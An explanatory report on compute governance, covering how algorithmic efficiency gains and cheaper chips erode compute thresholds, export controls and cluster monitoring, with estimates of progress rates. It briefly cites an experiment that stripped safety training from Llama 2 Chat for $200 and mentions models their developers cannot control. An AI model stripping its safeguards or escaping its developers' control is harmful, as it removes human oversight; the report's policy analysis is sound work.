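# Whether compute governance loses leverage as AI algorithms become more efficient

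## What is compute governance, and why might it work best early?

Compute governance is the attempt to influence AI development by controlling the hardware that AI depends on. Governments do this by setting rules for AI chips, the data centres that house them, or the largest training runs. The approach became prominent in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, a US executive order required companies to report very large training runs. Researchers who favour the approach have also warned that it may weaken with time. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, developers need less hardware to reach a given level of capability. Hardware controls may then have less leverage, meaning that they change less of what developers can do. If so, a government that waits to act will have less leverage when it does.

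### Training, inference and the counting of compute

"Compute" is the field's short word for computing power: the operations that chips perform to train or run an AI model, or the chips themselves. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A total number of FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Training compute is a total, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it:

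training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that show the scale of AI training. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, of which a developer might achieve 30% in practice. A single H100 would take about 19 million hours, or more than two thousand years, to complete a training run of GPT-4's size. A cluster of 20,000 would take about 39 days and cost roughly $100 million to rent at the cloud prices of the time. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the level that the 2023 executive order singled out, would cost five times as much on the same assumptions.

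A model acquires its abilities during training. A program passes large amounts of data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a user's question, which leaves the weights unchanged. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular models perform so many that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's cloud division has said that inference makes up 90% of its own workload.

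In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, while running it takes only a few. A trained model is also easy to copy, since the weights of the leading openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on its development, because thieves or insiders can take a finished model, and its new owners can run it on computers that no regulator knows about. Development is also the stage that uses large, visible quantities of hardware.

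Training compute is a plausible target for governance because experiments have shown a fairly regular relationship between compute and what a model can do. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. A language model's error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text, and it falls roughly as a power law as training compute increases. The simplest form is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Developers can keep reducing the loss for as long as they can pay for more compute, but each such reduction takes ten times as much compute as the last. The constants depend on the algorithm, so a better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute.

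Loss is only a proxy for capability. Performance on a particular task, such as solving a type of math problem, can stay flat as compute grows and then jump. Some researchers attribute the jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Still, developers have acted as if more compute generally brings more capability. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Hardware price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of chips buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on larger clusters.

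### Why regulators chose hardware

AI development takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, compared these inputs and gave four reasons for concluding that compute is the easiest to govern.

Regulators can detect large computing clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Detection has limits, since a state could put a data centre underground, and a satellite photograph does not show whether the machines inside a building are training a model or serving web pages.

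Regulators can also withhold compute. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users from it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. Once algorithms and data are published, anyone can copy them, and many people can use them at once. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also easy to measure, unlike the talent of a research team. Inspectors can count chips and read their speed, memory and communication bandwidth from a specification sheet, which makes it easier to set a legal limit.

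The last reason is that few companies make the hardware, and this concentration strengthens the other three reasons. A regulator that monitors a handful of factories can know roughly how many advanced chips are made and who buys them. Such oversight can also leave ordinary electronics alone, because data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

### The chip supply chain in 2026

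The supply chain for AI chips remains narrow. Nvidia, the largest designer, accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Huawei, which supplied roughly 6% of chips in 2025, has a separate manufacturing supply chain because US controls restrict its access to the main one. The other designers send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue, including revenue from older types of chip, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC also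 essentially controls the advanced packaging process that joins processor and memory into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, and developing them took decades. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive part of an AI chip, comes mostly from three firms. SK hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, as Jie reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that 권 reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated than their production,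 but Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

### Thresholds, export controls and monitoring

Governments have used or considered three main instruments. One is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer must follow certain rules, such as notifying the government or sharing the results of safety tests. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Thresholds are meant to single out the few models that most deserve scrutiny and exempt the rest from the paperwork.

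Export controls deny chips, or the equipment for making them, to buyers in particular countries. In October 2022, the US barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations, and it has since tightened and then partly loosened the rules. The US and several allies also restrict exports of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to produce itself.

Registration and monitoring schemes require the owners of large clusters to disclose where their chips are and, in stricter versions, what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to establish location: inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, or the chips' location could be verified from how long they take to respond to servers around the world. To show that no forbidden training run had taken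 place, a data centre's operator would keep a log of the centre's work, let outsiders check it, and demonstrate that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for such a run.

### The argument for acting early

All these instruments depend on present conditions, in which frontier training is expensive and few companies supply the hardware. The argument that delay has a cost starts from there:

1. Control over compute restrains dangerous AI when dangerous capabilities take a great deal of compute to create and that compute comes from few suppliers.
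2. Over time, the compute needed for a given capability falls, and capable hardware spreads to more owners.
3. Much of this change is impossible or very hard to reverse.
4. Leverage that governments neither use nor preserve now may therefore be gone by the time evidence of serious harm arrives.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act will come late, after much of the leverage has gone. It does not settle what early action should be. A government can use its leverage now, for instance by forbidding certain training runs, or preserve it by tracking chips and keeping the supply chain narrow, so that a later government could still forbid those runs.

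Sastry and colleagues include a mild version of the argument in their list of limitations. They write that compute governance is more effective when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when large training runs need large data centres. Each condition is slowly weakening, because algorithms need fewer operations every year, a dollar buys more operations, and new techniques may let developers split a training run among several smaller sites. Compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year as a result. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and using other policies for dangers that need little compute, but they do not conclude that governments should hurry.

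Scher and Thiergart also argue for an early start, but mainly because preparation takes time. They name algorithmic progress and distributed training, which splits a run among many sites, as core difficulties for any international agreement on AI. But most of the verification methods they examine need years of research before anyone can rely on them, and some of the slowest tasks, such as tracking existing chips, have to begin well before an agreement does. This would be true even if the compute needed for dangerous capabilities never fell.

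Barnett gave the fullest statement of the argument in August 2026. He describes a regime that major governments might one day want, in which states ban training above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the ban. He lists continued algorithmic progress among the developments that would make such a regime unachievable. At the extreme, if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, no plausible inspection system could prevent that training. Hardware may also spread to places where nobody tracks it. Once a dangerous model has been trained, its developer has no reliable way to prove to other states that every copy has been deleted. Barnett considers many of these developments difficult or almost impossible to reverse.

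Much of the argument depends on Barnett's further claim that nobody can say in advance how much proliferation is too much, or how capable a model will be before it is trained, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He therefore recommends preserving their ability to govern compute through measures such as tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing ways to monitor chips, at what he considers a relatively small cost today. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the same institute, whose researchers have drafted a proposal for an international ban on large training runs. The most urgent versions of the argument thus come from people who already think governments may need to stop frontier AI development. The claim that compute becomes harder to govern has wider support.

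### Where the premises are in dispute

Critics can object that some dangerous capabilities need little compute in the first place. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed earlier methods with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A specialised biological model of similar size might help someone design a pathogen. Modifying an existing model can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's openly available Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Controls on large clusters never had much leverage over such work, so delaying them loses little in these cases.

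Hardly anyone disputes that the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling, but estimates of the rate range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year in the studies that Barnett cites. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed for a particular level of capability, such as that of GPT-4, falls over time while the compute needed for the frontier rises. If the gravest dangers appear first in the most capable models, a small number of developers with huge clusters will encounter them first, and a regulator can still reach those developers through their hardware. If the danger instead lies at some fixed level of capability, more and more developers will be able to reach that level, including some whom no regulator is watching. Much of the disagreement about declining leverage is about which of these two situations matters more.

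The spread of hardware is contentious for a similar reason. Large cloud companies own a growing share of AI compute, but the absolute number of chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly. Barnett argues that the number matters rather than the share, because a stock of untracked chips large enough for one dangerous training run would defeat a ban, however small a fraction of the world's total it was.

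Acting early may also weaken the leverage that compute governance relies on. A country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, and once it succeeds, the controls lose their effect. Sastry and colleagues report that some critics thought the United States had imposed its 2022 controls too soon and should have kept China dependent on suppliers in democratic countries. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before. The objection is strongest against early denial of chips and much weaker against registration, which gives the owner of a cluster little reason to seek another supplier. Registration has other drawbacks, including exposing commercial secrets and giving governments more power over a resource that much of the economy uses.

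## How do better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken a compute rule?

A compute rule sets a limit in operations or chips, but governments adopt such rules because of what AI models can do. Better algorithms and cheaper chips make the limit a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities, and their effects multiply.

### Why the two gains multiply

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per FLOP of training. New algorithms, better data and better training techniques all raise it, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts all three as algorithmic progress. Hardware price-performance determines what each operation costs. If new chips last as long and run as steadily as old ones, doubling their price-performance halves the price of an operation.

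*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how money becomes performance in two steps. A developer spends i dollars to buy b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h stands for hardware price-performance. Training then uses those operations to produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). If a developer can buy twice as many operations per dollar and needs only a third as many to reach the same performance, it spends a sixth of the money.

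Pilz and colleagues leave these functions general. Constant annual rates turn them into formulas that anyone can use. Suppose that a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today and that this compute costs K0 dollars. If algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold a year and price-performance improves h-fold a year, then after t years:

compute needed = C0 / g^t

cost of that compute = K0 / (g × h)^t

Only g affects a rule that counts operations. Both g and h matter to a rule that works because large training runs are expensive.

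Image recognition provides a check on the second formula. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Algorithmic advances halved the compute required every nine months, which makes g about 2.5, and price-performance doubled about every two years, which makes h about 1.4. Costs should therefore have fallen about 3.6-fold a year, from $1,000 to about $6 over four years.

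A training run closer to the frontier might cost $100 million today. Suppose that g is 3 and h is 1.37. Several of the estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put g at 3 or slightly above, and an h of 1.37 means that price-performance doubles every 2.2 years. With these values, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.37 = 4.11 each year, so a developer could reach the same capability for about $24 million after one year, $5.9 million after two and $1.4 million after three. Most of the fall comes from better algorithms, which alone would reduce the cost to $3.7 million after three years. Cheaper chips alone would reduce it to $39 million.

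A value of 1.37 for h is now slightly low. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the run would cost $1.1 million after three years. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers who rent chips may even see prices rise. Nebius, a cloud company, announced that it would raise its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

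The $1.4 million covers only the compute for one successful run. A developer also needs data and researchers who can manage large-scale training, so fewer organisations could carry out such a run than could pay for the chips.

### When a large run fits on a small cluster

Falling costs let more developers attempt a training run, but a regulator may still be able to find them for as long as a run needs a large cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. One reason Scher and colleagues did not set the limit lower is that small clusters are hard to find. They think governments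 could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but might find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100.

Sixteen H100s, running at 40% of peak speed for a year, perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. Suppose that some capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is 500 times as much. The time that algorithmic progress needs to close a gap of that kind is

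t = ln(gap) / ln(g)

A 500-fold gain takes about 5.7 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 2.7 years at 10-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold. The 60-fold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works). The same formula gives the times for other hardware:

| Hardware, running for one year | Gap to 10^26 FLOP | Years at 3× | Years at 10× | Years at 60× |
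|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed | 8-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 H100s at 50%, with a faster number format | 200-fold | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 H100s at 40% | 500-fold | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 H100 at 40% | 8,000-fold | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The second row follows Scher and colleagues, who assume that developers would use an eight-bit number format, which doubles the chip's speed but loses some precision.

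These times are arithmetic, not a forecast. They depend far more on g than on the size of the cluster, because they grow only with the logarithm of the gap. A tenfold error in the gap moves the date by about two years at 3-fold progress and by seven months at 60-fold. Cheaper chips don't change these times, since the draft treaty limits computing capacity, not the number of chips. But they let more people afford a cluster of the permitted size. If price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $50,000 after 5.7 years.

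A constant g is a simplification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the neural-network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7. Another such jump could close much of the gap with little warning. The formula also has no lower bound, although some capabilities may always need more compute than 16 chips can provide.

A rate measured on large runs may not apply to small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds much larger efficiency gains for developers at the frontier than for those who train small models. If so, the time for a 16-chip cluster is longer than the formula gives. It is also longer if the developers who find the best methods keep them secret.

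The formula describes training from scratch, but a developer can also start from an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. If a capability can be added to an openly released model, that model's developer may already have done the 10^26 FLOP of training.

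### Falling below a threshold and escaping notice

A training run can fall below the law's compute threshold, or it can fit on hardware that nobody monitors. Barnett separates these two failures, which people often treat as one, because they require different remedies.

If a legal threshold is set at 10^26 FLOP and a capability takes exactly that much compute to train, almost any efficiency gain brings the training run below the threshold. After a year of 3-fold progress, the run needs 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer no longer has to report it. But at 30% of peak speed, the run would still occupy 20,000 H100s for about 65 days, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. A regulator that can see the cluster only has to lower the threshold to cover the run again.

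To keep covering the same capability, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by g every year, but a lower threshold covers more developers. After three years of 3-fold progress, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 3.7 × 10^24. At the cloud prices that Sastry and colleagues used, a run at the original threshold costs about $500 million. With h = 1.37, a run at the lowered threshold would cost about $7 million three years later. By then, a rule meant for a few of the world's richest companies would apply to many ordinary businesses.

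Changing the legal compute threshold achieves little if a training run fits on unmonitored hardware. Regulators must then find smaller clusters, which are more numerous and have more owners. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the minimum cluster size that inspectors must monitor also shrinks threefold a year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider it wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start.

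In the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the training run drops below a fixed threshold almost at once. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the run takes 5.7 years to fit on 16 H100s, and a regulator can amend the rule in that time. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, the regulator has a year and a half, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

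A run that illegally exceeds the threshold can also escape notice. Barnett's example is training distributed across clusters that are each too small for anyone to monitor.

The draft treaty shows how the two limits can support each other. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, the owner of a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban. Better algorithms would let the owner train a more capable model without reaching 10^24 FLOP, but they would not shorten the two years, because that many operations take the same time whatever the algorithm.

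### Why large developers tend to reach new capabilities first

Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also raise the performance that a given budget buys, which lets the largest developers reach higher capabilities. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. In the cost example, the combined gain over three years was a factor of 69. A developer could then do for $1.4 million what used to take $100 million, while one that still spent $100 million would have 69 times as much effective compute, meaning physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

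Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with three developers whose budgets never change: a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first because it started closest, followed by the smaller company and eventually the individual. All three gain at every step, so by the time the others reach X, the large investor has moved on to capabilities that they cannot yet afford.

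Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others can reproduce a capability the critical period. Governments and developers can use it to study a danger and prepare for it. With constant budgets and constant rates, its length is

critical period = ln(budget of leader / budget of follower) / ln(g × h)

If better algorithms (g) and cheaper chips (h) together cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 4.11 each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches it about 3.3 years after the leader. If g were 60 instead of 3, the delay would be about one year. Faster progress therefore leaves less time to prepare, even when the leader stays ahead.

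In practice, the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With g × h still at 4.11, a developer whose budget stayed flat would fall more than ten months further behind every year. Leaders also keep some of their efficiency gains to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developer-specific technology can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

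Followers can catch up faster than the formula predicts. If the leader publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, the critical period ends at once because nobody has to repeat the training. The leader's advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute now brings almost no improvement on that task.

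Diminishing returns have a milder effect of the same kind. If loss follows a power law and every developer's effective compute grows by the same factor, the ratio of the leader's loss to a follower's stays constant, but the absolute difference shrinks. Whether that helps the follower depends on the use, because in some areas, such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can still win most of the profit.

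### Fixed dangers and relative advantages

Sastry and colleagues argue that how much efficiency gains weaken compute governance depends largely on whether absolute or relative capability matters more. A danger is absolute if it begins at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, for example, remains dangerous even when someone else has a better model. The access effect then applies in full, and a government that wants to keep everyone below that level loses leverage as efficiency improves.

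The decline matters much less when the danger depends on who is ahead, as when a government worries that a rival state will have the most capable models. If both countries have the same algorithms, an export control that halves the rival's chips also halves its effective compute, however large g has become. Regulators also keep their leverage over dangers that first appear in the most capable models, as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

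Defence could make even a fixed danger less serious. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models to find and repair software vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them with a weaker model. Even near a performance ceiling, these developers could run many more copies of their models than an attacker could. But this requires a long enough critical period and someone to pay for the work. Defensive systems may also need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks. In some fields the attacker has a lasting advantage. For example, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

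Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical software, but expect a period when AI systems can attack software that hasn't yet been secured. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, though they offer biological weapons only as a possible example. One such technology would be enough to make a policy that relies on defence fail.

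Models that their own developers cannot control pose a different kind of absolute danger. Nobody could safely use such a model for defence, and a responsible company that declined to build one would not stop others from building it later. Pilz and colleagues argue that if the leading developers pause at a dangerous level, they give up the performance effect, but the access effect continues to bring that level within reach of more developers as long as chips and algorithms improve. A pause is therefore likely to work only while few developers can reach that level, and a long one might require global oversight of compute.

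## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

How long a government can wait depends mostly on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Researchers have estimated g since 2020, first for image recognition and then for language models, and their central estimates range from less than 2 to about 60. The highest estimates come from recent models, but the newer studies also measure something different, so the higher estimates don't prove that progress has sped up.

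### The first measurements

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown trained the later networks from public code and counted the operations each one took to reach that accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

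Even this controlled measurement depended on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Minor changes to the training schedule often altered the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of 2 to 4. The rate also varied between tasks. In machine translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed fell almost 4-fold a year.

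Retraining a decade of language models would cost far more, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to existing results. They collected the size, training data and loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law with two inputs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

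L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data.

Ho and colleagues then allowed both inputs to become more productive over time. A model published t years after a reference date performs as if it had N × e^(nt) parameters and D × e^(dt) tokens, and the fit has to find the rates n and d. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to better algorithms and raises n or d. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

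halving time of the compute needed = ln 2 / (n + d)

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this model and tested each one by predicting each data point from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months. Combining several versions gave 7.5 months, which makes n + d about 1.1 and means the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year. Much of the policy literature takes its 3-fold figure from this result.

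The uncertainty is much larger than that literature tends to suggest. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or a fall of 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. The conference version widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the evidence for policymakers, quotes a range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study, close to the preprint's narrower interval.

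The interval is wide partly because developers improved their algorithms and increased their compute at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the two effects on the loss statistically. Good data is also scarce, especially from before 2017. Projecting the trend over many years is another problem. A halving time of 7.5 months implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain. Their estimate also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering.

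### Estimates from models released since 2023

The highest well-known estimate comes from a December 2025 MIRI analysis by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each of several index scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to them. The slope of each line gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

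The median slope was a 16-fold annual fall in the compute needed. A weighted mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. Scher did not fully trust either number. The forecast in MIRI's analysis, which also draws on the earlier literature, is about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

The slopes in the weighted mean ranged from 8.6-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, so its exact value means little. But one or two unusual models do not account for the high result. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 could have inflated it, because many observers think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Excluding both lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

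Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such fast progress. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with about 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold reduction equivalent to 47-fold a year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model and produced about seven times as much text to complete the tests, so extra inference compute offset some of the saving in training.

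A statistical approach to the same period gives a lower figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in how much compute they used, so comparing them separates k from b. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

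This result depends on only twelve Llama models. The compute needed falls 4-fold a year with k from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. A low k means compute adds little capability, so a developer without the new algorithms would have needed much more of it for the same improvement. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1- and 50-fold.

In the same paper, Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all the models at once, which gave a fall of about 3-fold a year. That is probably too low, because models with more compute also tended to have better algorithms, and this method counts some of the algorithms' contribution as compute's. An ordinary regression gave 20-fold. Drawing lines through the most efficient models, much as Scher did, gave a median of 10-fold, with individual results from 2- to 400-fold. Ho and colleagues trusted this last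 method less than their main one, but Scher disagreed because it uses more models and makes fewer assumptions.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led both papers, reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, counting all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho set the interval by personal judgement rather than calculation. Ho believes the fall is several-fold a year mainly because the results of different methods are all consistent with that. But the studies are not fully independent, because Ho led two of them, and both Scher's analysis and the 2025 paper use Epoch AI's data.

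### Evidence for slower progress

Other recent estimates are at or below the lower end of Ho's interval. The MIT study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to separate the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period in the data, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

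The same data produce much higher rates when researchers look for the single most efficient model instead of measuring the whole field's progress. The least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or roughly 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or roughly 60-fold a year. One dataset can therefore support both the traditional estimate and Scher's highest one.

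The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest, offers a more controlled test. Volunteers compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same training data and eight H100s, and the organisers document every record. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses these records to calculate an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or 2.2-fold after adding a rough estimate for better data. The contest probably understates progress on large models, because its rules exclude many possible improvements and some algorithms help more at larger scale, but some of the winning tricks may work only in the contest.

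*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. It estimated the highest scores that developers could typically achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether later models exceeded them. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models still described the later ones well. The limit advanced consistently only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly gain in compute efficiency across all tasks, which should have carried the best later models well past the old limits. They fit better with fast progress on the skills that developers worked on hardest.

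The newest estimate is also low, at 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5- to 7.5-fold. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which pooled four earlier estimates. Tadepalli, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress, so the main estimate in the pool is for the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test, which falls about 3.2-fold a year. The other three concern training. The pooled figure is therefore only indirect evidence about the compute that a training run needs.

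Developers know more about their own training runs than outside researchers do, but they publish little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about 4-fold a year.

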